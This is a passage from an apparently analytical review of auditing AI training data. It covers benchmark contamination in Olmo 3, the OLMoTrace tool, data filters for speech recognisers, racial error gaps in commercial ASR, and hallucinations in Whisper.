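*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar mistake, which the researchers caught themselves. They had taken their logic test and some of their training data from the same pool of questions. Their script did not check that pool because they assumed they were using it only for testing. They later checked it and found that 175 of the 450 test questions shared a run of 13 tokens with the training data. Removing those questions changed the scores of different versions of their model by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

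Olmo 3's published ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copied puzzles are the likely reason. They may be right, but the model was also being trained on other reasoning problems, and nobody has repeated the training without the copies. The score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous training round, where they found no copies.

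A black-box auditor could have generated new puzzles and compared Olmo's scores on the old and new ones. A gap would have been suspicious, but only a search of the training data could show that the old puzzles were there and which round of training included them. The developers have since removed the copies from the dataset, which helps only models trained on it after the removal.

### Equivalent questions

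Spiesberger and colleagues searched for equivalents and found at least one for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. They call training on such equivalents soft contamination. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents. The team also checked which filters developers had disclosed for nine model releases, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. For eight of the releases, the developers described only filters that compare characters or words. For the ninth, Gemini 2.5, the developer mentioned a filter based on meaning but gave no details.

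These percentages depend on Gemini's judgments. The table below shows how often Gemini counted a pair as equivalent, grouped by the label the researchers had given the pair by hand.

| Relation between the two tasks, judged by hand | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Same task in different words | 100% | 96.5% |
| Test task is a special case of the training task | 69.6% | 83.5% |
| Training task solves only part of the test task | 4.3% | 5.5% |
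| Unrelated | 0% | 4.5% |

The judge missed real equivalents more often than it reported false ones, so the researchers believe their percentages are too low. But they counted a test question as contaminated if the judge matched it to any one of 100 candidates, so even rare false alarms can inflate the percentages. With a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, a judge looking at 100 unrelated texts would find at least one false equivalent 99% of the time.

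The MBPP result holds despite this objection, because for 90% of the exercises the single most similar text was already an equivalent. The CodeForces result is less certain, because the most similar text was an equivalent for only 28% of problems, and the figure rose to about three quarters only when the team checked all 100 candidates. In a test, the smaller model that judged most of the CodeForces pairs accepted 3 of 384 by mistake. At that rate, 100 unrelated texts would produce at least one false match 54% of the time, though a further grading step should have removed some of these. On the other hand, the team searched only 1% of the pretraining text, and a full search would surely find more equivalents.

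The term "equivalent" is also used loosely. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two tasks looked different but were solved by the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP exercise is to check whether two lists share an element, and its match is to list the shared elements. Almost any large collection of code will contain tasks like these, so finding a match for every MBPP exercise reflects how ordinary the exercises are as much as what is in Olmo's data.

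An equivalent task may come with a wrong answer. The match for an exercise on the volume of a sphere is a C function that multiplies by (4/3). In C, dividing the integer 4 by the integer 3 gives 1, so every volume comes out a quarter too small.

### Whether equivalents raise scores

Finding equivalents in the training data doesn't show that they helped the model. To test whether they do, Spiesberger and colleagues gave models extra training on half of a benchmark, in its original or a disguised form, and tested them on both halves. They disguised the MuSR mysteries by having a language model write a new story around each chain of clues, sometimes after changing clues that didn't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced colours with shapes. For MBPP, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write different solutions.

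In each cell of this table, the first number is the score on the half of the benchmark that the model had trained on, and the second is the score on the other half. Single numbers are scores on the whole benchmark.

| Extra training for Olmo 3 | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Equivalents | 86–88 / 86–88 | 28–39 / 28–37 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
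| Similar texts that are not equivalents | 65–69 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

The model improved by about 20 points on MuSR mysteries it had never seen in any form, but it did no better on True Detective, another collection of mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the model improves on one benchmark without improving at the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

The results in the other two columns fit this less well. Equivalents of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and one kind made the model worse. Equivalents of MBPP exercises raised the score by 7 points on unseen exercises but by almost 12 on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. The larger gain on HumanEval looks like ordinary learning, and the researchers suggest that their rewritten solutions were unusually good training material.

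The MuSR training examples included worked reasoning from much stronger models, one of which solved 91.6% of the mysteries. The similar texts in the last row came from Olmo's own training data, apparently without such reasoning. Some of the difference between those rows may therefore also come from better explanations rather than from equivalence.

That experiment used a very large dose. In a more realistic one, the team took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with equivalents of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. The aim was to match the natural rate, which they estimated at 4 equivalents per 10,000 training texts for any one test question. They compared the result with training on the ordinary examples alone. These are the scores on the 125 other mysteries, averaged over 20 attempts at each:

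| Model | Before | Clean, 5 passes | With equivalents, 5 passes | Clean, 10 passes | With equivalents, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 51.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 56.4 | 69.0 | 63.3 | 74.7 |

After ten passes through the data, the models trained on equivalents were ahead by 10 to 11 points on mysteries they had not seen, and by 13 to 17 points on mysteries whose equivalents they had seen.

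More than half of Olmo's lead on unseen mysteries came from the clean model getting worse between the fifth pass and the tenth. The clean model ended at 51%, about what guessing between two suspects would achieve. After five passes, the equivalents had given Olmo no advantage. The results for the two Qwen models are stronger evidence, because their clean versions kept improving and still fell behind. An earlier version of the experiment gave mixed results, with the clean Qwen3 model slightly ahead on the unseen half.

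It is also doubtful that the rate of equivalents in the experiment was natural. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated it from MBPP, whose exercises are among the most common programming tasks, and then applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no equivalents in Olmo's data. Each mystery had only four equivalents, but together they made up 5% of the examples, and the model went through them ten times. Elsewhere the paper estimates that an MBPP exercise has between tens and a hundred equivalents in a collection of about 350 million texts. That would be at most 3 in 10 million, which is hard to reconcile with 4 in 10,000.

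True Detective is not a good control either. Olmo scored 28.3% on it before the extra training, which is close to guessing. If the mysteries are far too hard for the model, a real improvement in its reasoning might not raise its score.

Some research points the opposite way. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text plus up to 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark. The copies greatly improved the models' scores on the original questions, but the scores fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers. The models had therefore memorised the text and learned no mathematics from it. But even the largest model may have been too small to generalise. It had 344 million weights, about a twentieth of the size of Olmo 3 7B, and could solve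 almost no MATH problems to begin with.

The effect of leaked questions also depends on how much other training a model gets. Schaeffer and colleagues found that large amounts of fresh text diluted the effect of the copies. *The Contamination Paradox* describes earlier work in which leaked questions had little or no effect on models trained for as long as commercial ones usually are. The equivalents in Olmo's pretraining text may therefore matter much less than those in its final rounds of training.

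Schaeffer and colleagues also came across a fault in published scoring code. EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, scored MATH's own reference solutions at only about 70%. The researchers worked with the program's developers to correct the fault, and the reference solutions now score 100%. Anyone could have found it without training data or a model by running the correct answers through the program. Two of the researchers work for EleutherAI, so they were not entirely outsiders.

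Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since they could search its training data only because its developers had published it. When the data is secret, auditors have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that these behavioural signals are often weak. Open models help with this problem too, because researchers can try out behavioural tests on a model whose training data they know, as *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) did with Olmo.

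### Knowledge older than its date

Searching training data can also explain faults unrelated to benchmarks. Developers often publish a cutoff date, after which a model has no training data, and users reasonably assume that the model's knowledge is current up to that date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption using monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023.

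They then measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token, so a perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. The model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month with the lowest perplexity, since that is the month whose text the model predicts best.

Three older models trained on a dataset called the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the month the Pile's makers copied Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019.

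To find out why, the researchers indexed almost four trillion tokens of open training data. For each Wikipedia page, they retrieved the ten documents that best matched its wording, and kept those that differed from a monthly version of the page by less than 20% of their characters. They dated each remaining document to the month of the version it most resembled. In RedPajama's data, over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from before 2023.

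Most of the old text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use. A crawl from 2023 includes websites that copied a Wikipedia page years earlier and never updated the copy. Developers tried to remove duplicates, but their software often missed copies that differed only in spacing or footnote numbers. Falcon's web dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained old copies of its pages from other sites.

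The best evidence that old web copies of Wikipedia make a model's effective cutoff earlier comes from two versions of the Pythia model. One was trained on the Pile as published, which includes the March 2020 Wikipedia three times. The other was trained on the Pile without duplicates, and its effective cutoff was earlier because removing the deliberate repetitions gave the old copies more influence.

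A model with an old effective cutoff can still have learned about later events. RedPajama may well name the winner of a 2022 election correctly, even if its perplexity is lower on the 2019 version of the politician's page than on later versions. Cheng and colleagues rescaled each model's results to run from 0 to 1, so their curves show when perplexity was lowest but not how much lower it was. For New York Times articles, which don't change after publication, the effective cutoffs they could test matched the stated ones.

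The outside researchers, all from Johns Hopkins University, needed a model's probabilities to measure its effective cutoff, but they needed its training data only to explain the gap. Even a black-box audit can estimate a cutoff by asking about dated events. *LLMLagBench* (2025) did this for Grok-4 and placed its cutoff at late 2024 or after. The Allen Institute's article *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) quotes Marone as saying that the team analysed some closed models in the same way but could not verify the results. The institute has an obvious interest in praising Olmo's openness, but the point is sound. The article mentions no correction by any developer.

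### From an answer back to the training text

All of these searches started with a text that someone already suspected. OLMoTrace starts with the model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it compares each answer from an Olmo model with that model's full training data, which for the largest one was 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It takes about four and a half seconds for an answer of typical length:

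1. Find every passage in the answer that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
2. Keep the passages least likely to occur by chance. The software estimates this by multiplying together the frequencies of their tokens, which favours long passages and rare words. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 passages.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge passages that overlap and excerpts from the same document.
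5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the answer, and show them beside the highlighted passages.

The search is fast because the list of positions is sorted alphabetically. Suppose that the answer contains "the cat slept" and the training data is "the cat sat on the mat". In the list, "the cat slept" would fall between "the cat sat on the mat" and "the mat". The longest match, here "the cat", is always at the start of one of these two neighbours, so a single search finds it.

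In one example, Olmo generates a statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace shows web pages with the same words. In another, Olmo solves a mathematics competition problem, and the line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 is also in its training data.

The match doesn't prove that Olmo copied the line, because 210 is the correct answer and a model that had learned to do the calculation would write the same thing. The Space Needle's date is on so many web pages that any ten of them could be removed from the training data without changing Olmo's answer. A document that did influence the model may never appear in the results, because it makes the same point in different words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

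The retrieved documents are not always relevant either. In an early test, a human expert rated the top document for each of 98 answers on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.90. OLMoTrace also has trouble with code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on programs with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, and on passages longer than 15 tokens the tool was much worse than a competing method at finding the source.

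Counting words across the whole training set can reveal more than retrieving a few documents. Yuan He and colleagues at Oxford noticed that language models may accept "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl Maradona" more readily than the same statement with the names reversed. According to Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025), they counted names in Olmo's training data and found that the model preferred sentences that began with a common name and ended with a rare one. When both names were common, the difference largely disappeared.

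A black-box audit could have found the inconsistency, but could not have linked it to actual counts in the training data. The pattern covers many thousands of pairs, so it is better evidence than a single matching document. It is still a correlation, because famous people differ from their siblings in more than how often their names appear. As with the word "delve", only retraining could confirm the cause.

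## Speech recognition experiments that change the training data

To confirm that a suspect part of the training data causes a fault, an auditor has to retrain the model without that part and change nothing else. This requires both open data and open code. Training a large recogniser twice is expensive, so researchers usually run these experiments on small models or further train a finished model.

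### Planting a fault on purpose

Speech recognisers sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write fluent text unrelated to what anyone said. In *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, Frieske and Shi (2024) tested whether bad training data could cause this. They trained one recogniser on 104,000 audiobook clips, then trained four more of the same design on those clips plus 10,000 deliberately paired with the wrong transcript. They mismatched the extra clips in a different way for each of the four models.

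| Extra clips | Average WER | Main new error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | |
| Different recordings, each with a different wrong transcript | 13.9% | Invented sentences |
| Ten mismatched pairs, repeated many times | 15.4% | Words that repeat in a loop |
| Repeated recordings, with a different wrong transcript each time | 12.2% | Little change |
| Different recordings, with the same few wrong transcripts | 27.4% | Copies of those transcripts |

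The error types became clear only when the researchers doubled the number of mismatched clips.

The result in the last row may help explain why Whisper tends to transcribe title music as "Subtitles by SWISS TXT". A subtitle credit is one text attached to many different recordings, so this looks like the same kind of copying.

Frieske and Shi argue that one cannot tell a hallucinating model from a sound one by WER. This is a little too strong, since all four models had a higher average WER than the clean model. But WER does not show what kind of error a model makes. The looping model scored worse than the one that invented sentences, although a reader can easily spot a loop and may well believe an invented sentence.

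Adding a second of random noise to the start of each clip made the model trained on different wrong transcripts invent more sentences, but had little effect on the clean model. A black-box audit, which doesn't use the training data, could therefore have found the weakness, though not its cause. The same noise was too weak to expose the fault on Common Voice, whose recordings are already noisy.

This experiment shows that mismatched transcripts can cause hallucination, but not that they are the usual cause. Frieske and Shi paired clips and transcripts at random, whereas a misaligned subtitle on the web usually matches speech a few seconds earlier or later.

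Some later researchers have looked for the cause inside the model instead. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) switched off parts of two recognisers in turn. Skipping the last stage of sound processing changed the output for nearly every clip, while skipping a middle stage made little difference. They describe this as a precondition for hallucination rather than its full cause. Akeret cites work that traced over three quarters of one Whisper model's hallucinations to three of its 20 decoder attention heads, small components that help choose the next word. Retraining those three heads cut the share of speechless clips that produced text from 99.97% to 15.51%.

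For *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), researchers collected 40,891 phrases that Whisper tends to invent, in 100 languages, and generated synthetic speech clips of them. They then trained Whisper further on these clips and on clips without speech, labelled as having no text. The rate of invented text over silence fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, and the model became better at recognising the phrases when somebody said them. It still produced text for 47.8% of real recordings without voices, and every retrained version did worse than the original on FLEURS.

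This repair needed Whisper's weights but not its original training data. The paper also warns about datasets that Whisper transcribed. Their makers filter out hallucinated transcripts. This improves the data, but the paper argues that models trained on it still hallucinate. An auditor who read only the cleaned data would not find the problem.

### Misaligned subtitles in YODAS

The mismatches in an earlier version of YODAS, the collection of YouTube audio, were already there. It had 370,000 hours in 149 languages, and Peng, Shakeel and colleagues (2025), in *OWSM v4*, wanted to use it to train a new version of their open recogniser. They found clips with the wrong language label and subtitles that did not line up with the speech, so they cleaned the data in three steps:

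1. An existing OWSM model lined up the subtitles with the audio again and scored how well each short utterance matched its text. The team grouped the utterances into pieces of up to 30 seconds and dropped those without speech. This left 345,000 hours.
2. One program identified the language of the speech and another the language of the text. The team kept a piece only if both agreed with its label, which left 284,000 hours.
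3. The team ranked the utterances in each language by their score and discarded every piece that contained one from the worst 10%. This left 166,000 hours.

The last step targeted only a tenth of the utterances but removed 41% of the audio, because it discarded every piece that contained a bad utterance. If the bad utterances are scattered at random, a piece with *k* utterances is kept with probability 0.9ᵏ. For five utterances this is 59%, which matches the share of audio kept.

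To choose the cut-off, Peng and colleagues trained the same small OWSM model further on several versions of the data, each filtered to a different strictness. They tested each resulting model on long English presentations and on short Common Voice clips in 11 languages, three of which are shown here.

| Utterances treated as bad | Hours left | English presentations | German clips | Russian clips | Vietnamese clips |
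|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 284,000 | 5.0% | 85.7% | 65.5% | Over 100% |
| Worst 10% | 166,000 | 4.3% | 18.7% | 18.5% | 54.6% |
| Worst 30% | 43,000 | 4.6% | 17.4% | 22.4% | 47.0% |

Without the last step, the WER was over 100% in nine of the 11 languages because the model often got stuck repeating a few tokens. The problem hardly appeared in the English presentations, so a developer who tested only on those would probably have missed it.

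This is strong evidence that the misaligned subtitles caused the worse results, because the models started out identical and the ones that did better had less audio to learn from. The evidence about language labels is weaker, because every model in the test trained on data that had already passed the language check. The 61,000 hours removed at that step also do not measure how many labels were wrong, since language-identification programs make mistakes too.

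The finished OWSM v4 models are much better than their predecessors. One of them beat the equivalent v3.1 model in all 102 languages of FLEURS. But the new models were also trained on about twice as much speech recognition data and used a more detailed representation of the sound, so the cleaning explains only part of the improvement.

Two of the seven researchers on Peng's team had helped to build YODAS, so they were not complete outsiders. Anyone who ran the badly trained model on Common Voice would have noticed the looping, but the team needed the YODAS audio and subtitles to find the cause. They said they would publish the cleaned data and the scripts.

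When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on version 3 of YODAS, the newest, recognition was best without the score filter in six of seven languages. In French, discarding the worst 30% of the data raised the WER from 17.2% to 21.8%. They suggest that the filter no longer helps because YouTube's automatic subtitles have improved. That is plausible, but the two tests differed in other ways. The newer one started from a model that had already trained on cleaned YODAS data, and it used only about 100 hours for every language except English, so each discarded hour mattered more. Running the same test on both versions, with the same number of hours, would show whether better subtitles explain the change.

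### Which filters helped OLMoASR

Ngo and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of data filters on English web audio. For OLMoASR, they collected three million hours of audio with 17 million transcripts. Cutting the recordings into segments left 2.4 million hours, and removing segments where the speech or the text was not in English left two million. They then filtered this data in different ways and trained their smallest model on each filtered set. This model has 39 million weights and uses Whisper's design. The WER below is an average over 14 test sets of short clips.

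| Transcripts removed | Hours kept | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.01 million | 37.2% |
| Mostly capitals or mostly lower case | 1.37 million | 32.4% |
| With repeated lines | 1.21 million | 22.7% |
| With repeated lines, or mostly capitals | 1.14 million | 21.9% |
| With repeated lines, or mostly capitals or lower case | 0.94 million | 22.6% |
| Too different from a machine transcript | 0.91 million | 20.7% |

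Single-case text and repetition are signs that a machine wrote the transcript. Many older recognisers produce only one case, because capitalisation is hard to infer from sound alone. People rarely type a whole transcript in one case, as Radford and colleagues noted when they filtered Whisper's data.

Ngo and colleagues also associate repeated lines with machine transcripts, but do not explain how they arise. Scrolling captions are one likely source. A new line appears at the bottom of the screen, then moves up when the next one arrives, so a file that records each screen contains every line twice:

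- the meeting starts at ten
- the meeting starts at ten
- please bring your notes
- please bring your notes

A recogniser trained on transcripts with repeated lines may learn to write everything twice. Even if it recognised every word correctly, the extra copies would count as insertions and its WER would be 100%. This could explain why removing repeated lines lowered the WER by 14.5 points, far more than removing transcripts based on letter case. A breakdown of the errors into substitutions, deletions and insertions would test this explanation, but the paper does not give one.

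Once the repeated lines were gone, removing lower-case transcripts as well made the model slightly worse. A machine-made lower-case transcript may still contain the right words, so it could be more useful to the model than no transcript.

The filter in the last row compares each uploaded transcript with one that a speech recogniser made from the same audio. It removes the uploaded transcript if more than about half the words differ across the whole recording, because the text probably belongs to something else. A similar check on short segments keeps the good parts of a badly aligned transcript.

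This filter gave the lowest WER, but it may also discard good data. If the older recogniser mistranscribed strongly accented speech, its transcript will differ from a correct human one, and the filter will remove the correct one. Ngo and colleagues do not report checking for this, but an outsider could, because the team published identifiers for both the unfiltered and filtered collections.

### How far the filter tests can be trusted

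Every filter used for OLMoASR changed the amount of data as well as its quality, so Ai2 goes too far when it claims in its announcement to isolate the effect of data quality "without confounding factors".

The amount of data probably explains little of the largest differences. Ngo and colleagues trained a slightly bigger model on random portions of their final dataset and found that going from 50,000 hours to one million improved the WER by only 2.1 points. The training settings they list also give every model about 2.2 million hours of audio, counting repeats, so a model with a smaller dataset went through it more often. A gain of 14.5 points from a dataset 40% smaller must come mainly from quality. It is less clear whether quality or amount explains the 1.2-point gap between the last filter and the fourth row of the table. Comparing each filtered set with a random sample of the same size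 would separate the two effects.

The smallest model may also be unusually sensitive to bad transcripts. Ngo and colleagues partly answered this objection by training larger models on unfiltered data, and they report that the full set of filters helped at every size. But they did not compare individual filters on the larger models.

The developers ran all these tests themselves, and they judged the filters on the same 14 test sets that they later used to compare OLMoASR with Whisper. Choosing filters this way tends to favour those that suit these recordings. The developers searched their training transcripts for text from only one of the test sets, the TED talks, and removed 286 transcripts that shared a run of ten tokens with it. Ai2 nevertheless says that the models saw none of the test sets during training. Anyone can now run the same search for the other 13 if the transcripts are still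 online.

So far, these experiments are mainly evidence that developers can find faults in their own data. Publication lets others repeat the tests, and the smallest model needs only one machine with Nvidia H100 processors.

### Comparing OLMoASR with Whisper

The finished OLMoASR models perform nearly as well as Whisper's. In the table, the OLMoASR models and the four smaller Whisper models are English-only, while the large Whisper model is multilingual.

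| Model size | OLMoASR, short clips | Whisper, short clips | OLMoASR, long recordings | Whisper, long recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 20.5% | 20.1% | 15.6% | 16.6% |
| Base | 16.6% | 16.9% | 12.9% | 13.2% |
| Small | 13.8% | 13.7% | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| Medium | 12.8% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 10.5% |
| Large | 12.6% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

The large row uses OpenAI's first large model. Its third lowered the figures to 11.7% and 9.8%.

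Where OLMoASR and Whisper have similar average word error rates (WER), their training data may still differ, because very different datasets can produce the same average. The models also perform differently on individual test sets. The medium OLMoASR model is better than Whisper's on one set of telephone calls, with a WER of 14.3% against 16.2%, and worse on recordings of dinner parties, with 28.5% against 25.3%. These differences could come from the training recordings or the filters.

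The differences between OLMoASR's and Whisper's results could also come from the training procedure. Ngo and colleagues used batches of 512 clips, twice as many as OpenAI, and did not tune the training settings for each size of model. A match on every test set would have shown that the public web contains enough well-transcribed English to build a recogniser like Whisper, but not which recordings OpenAI used. Likewise, the repeated lines in OLMoASR's collection do not show that Whisper trained on repeated lines.

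Comparisons between datasets are more informative when one team trains the same model on both. Ngo and colleagues trained a model on their own data and on the English part of YODAS, and the YODAS version was up to 2.7 points worse. They also trained it on the English data behind OWSM, which comes from research datasets. That version was only 0.2 points worse on short clips in the longest training run, but it had an unfair advantage because the OWSM data included the training portions of some of the test sets.

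### A leaderboard win with a hidden cost

Even when every transcript is correct, the training data may cover too narrow a range of speech. Checking clips one at a time cannot reveal this flaw.

In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz (2026) further trained a fast version of Whisper on 997 hours of Turkish speech. Gündüz chose the recordings to resemble the public tests on a Turkish leaderboard, and more than half came from one podcast collection. The model ranked first on the leaderboard by average score. But it did worse than the original Whisper model on a private test set of noisy recordings, which only the leaderboard's maintainer could run.

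The private recordings might have been unusual, so Gündüz looked for confirmation elsewhere. Another team at the same university had taken 100 Turkish sentences from FLEURS and made 20 versions of each, with different amounts of noise and compression.

| Test | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public: broadcast speech | 12.17% | 9.02% |
| Public: synthetic news voices | 11.54% | 11.92% |
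| Private: medical speech | 6.18% | 6.05% |
| Private: noisy recordings | 11.87% | 12.82% |
| FLEURS sentences, clean | 6.55% | 9.18% |
| FLEURS sentences, all 20 versions | 10.92% | 13.49% |

Gündüz calls this acoustic narrowing. Four related models with extra Turkish training also did worse than the original across the 20 versions. The most varied training mixture did the least damage, although the models differed in other ways too.

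An internal test had not revealed this because its clips, though left out of the training set, came from the same sources and had the same gaps. On one part of that test, a later model had a lower error rate than the original Whisper (7.52% against 8.00%), but it did worse than Whisper on FLEURS. A much larger test set did not solve the problem either. Gündüz recommends including at least one test set from an independent source.

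The private test, a black-box audit by an outsider, was enough to show that something was wrong, but explaining the fault required a list of the training sources. But a narrow dataset does not harm every model, as Gündüz showed with an experiment in Kazakh. Gündüz further trained two recognisers, Whisper and Meta's MMS, on the same 12.5 hours of volunteers' recordings, then tested them on five other kinds of speech, such as podcasts and parliamentary debates. Whisper's WER rose by 2.23 points, while that of MMS fell by 3.46. In two more runs of each model with different random settings, WER again rose for Whisper and fell for MMS.

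Gündüz suspects the cause is the part of Whisper that predicts each word partly from the words before it, which can overfit to the phrasing in a narrow dataset. MMS has no such part. The two models also differ in size and original training data, so this is a guess. But the result means that an auditor who has only the dataset cannot tell whether training on it will harm a model.

For a second attempt in Turkish, Gündüz started from a larger Whisper model and used 875 hours of audio from more varied sources. The new model was about as accurate as the unmodified one on the full FLEURS test, with an error rate of 8.16% against 8.26%, and more accurate on three tests that shared sources with its training data. Gündüz changed the model size, the data and the way of combining saved versions of the weights at the same time, so the results can't show which change helped.

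Gündüz trained the model again without synthetic speech, which made up about 30% of the new mixture and which someone inspecting the data might reasonably have considered a fault. The WER on FLEURS was practically unchanged, at 8.33% compared with 8.34% for the equivalent model trained with synthetic speech. On synthetic medical speech, the WER rose from 3.88% to 4.26%.

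## Audits of systems whose training data is closed

When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders cannot remove a suspect source from the data and retrain the model. They can still measure how often the system fails and for whom, and they can rule out some explanations for the failures by choosing their inputs carefully.

### Error rates for Black and white speakers

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds and matched the two groups by age, gender and clip length, which left 2,141 clips from each group. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Every system made more errors on Black speakers, with the smallest gap at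 Microsoft (27% against 15%) and the largest at Apple (45% against 23%). These figures are now out of date, but the way the researchers looked for the cause is still useful.

Recognisers of that period usually had an acoustic model, which dealt with sounds, and a language model, which judged what words were likely to come next. The researchers tested three explanations:

1. **Vocabulary.** They listed every word that each system had ever written in the test. For both groups, 98–99% of the words people said were on the list.
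2. **Grammar.** The companies' language models were secret, so the researchers used three public ones instead. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers', so the Black speakers were easier to predict, perhaps because they used fewer different words. Some grammar did cause trouble: "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor".
3. **Pronunciation.** They found 206 matched examples of Black and white speakers saying the same five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a". Averaged over the five systems, the WER was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers.

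Since the words in the last test were identical, the difference had to be in the sound. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were at fault, and that the likely cause was too little training audio from Black speakers. They had good evidence for the fault but were guessing at its cause, because only the companies knew what recordings they had used for training.

Region and recording equipment also affect how a clip sounds, and the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States while the white speakers lived in California. Comparing the same phrases doesn't remove that problem. Comparing the Black speakers with each other is more helpful. A linguist counted features of African American English in 50 clips from each of the three eastern sites.

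| Place | Dialect features per 100 words | Median WER |
|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 8.8 | 31% |
| Rochester, New York | 4.7 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California (white speakers) | not counted | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California (white speakers) | not counted | 15% |

The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette, which may have made them harder to recognise. But the Washington and Rochester interviews were both recorded digitally in 2016, so dialect better explains the difference between them.

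Later work by Wassink and colleagues, cited in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025), compared four ethnic dialects within the Pacific Northwest and also found a higher word error rate for African American speakers. Among sound features, dropped final consonants contributed to the errors most often, as when "cold" sounds like "coal". Scott, Liang and colleagues, in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, later used recordings from the same region to link the errors of four commercial systems to particular sounds.

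Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the guess about training data. They gave a recogniser extra training on Black speech, which narrowed the gap between Black and white tutors but did not close it. This fits a shortage of Black speech in the original data but doesn't prove one, since extra training on a group's speech would probably help whatever the original cause.

### Text that Whisper invents

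Koenecke also led the best-known audit of Whisper's hallucinations, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). In April and May 2023, the team sent 13,140 clips, averaging about ten seconds, to OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with people with and without aphasia. Researchers need permission to use AphasiaBank, so Whisper was probably not trained on it.

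The researchers ran every clip through Whisper twice, because invented text tends to change between runs while the transcript of real speech does not. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl on the first run and one about egg wash on the second. The researchers then checked by hand the clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said.

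The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 clips (1.4%) and, counting each run separately, in 312 of about 26,000 transcripts (1.2%). They judged 38% of the 312 to be harmful. Some described violence, some contained invented names, relationships or illnesses, and some imitated a broadcaster or gave a website address. Such errors could end up in patients' assessment records (Healthcare Brew, 2024).

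The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses any invention that was the same in both runs.

The researchers examined only the system's inputs and outputs. They found that speakers with aphasia were affected more often (1.7% of clips, against 1.2% for the others). These speakers also paused more. On average, 41% of their audio had no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the others. Once the researchers accounted for pauses and the number of words, aphasia itself no longer had a clearly significant effect.

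When the researchers ran the 187 clips again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. About two thirds of the clips had done so in both earlier runs, so chance can't explain the drop. They think an update in late November was responsible. Outsiders had measured a serious fault through an interface, and OpenAI had largely fixed it, without anyone outside the company seeing the training data. It isn't known whether the audit influenced the update.

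Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text when they gave the same 187 clips to five other companies' services, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison was unfair to Whisper because they had chosen the clips on which Whisper failed. The conclusion is also out of date, since in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) the recognisers Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25–29% of files that contained only noise.

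### Did the inventions come from subtitles?

When a speaker retelling a fairy tale said "Cinderella danced with the prince and…", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" to the transcript. It very likely learned this phrase from the subtitles of online videos, just as "Subtitles by SWISS TXT" pointed to Swiss television as a source.

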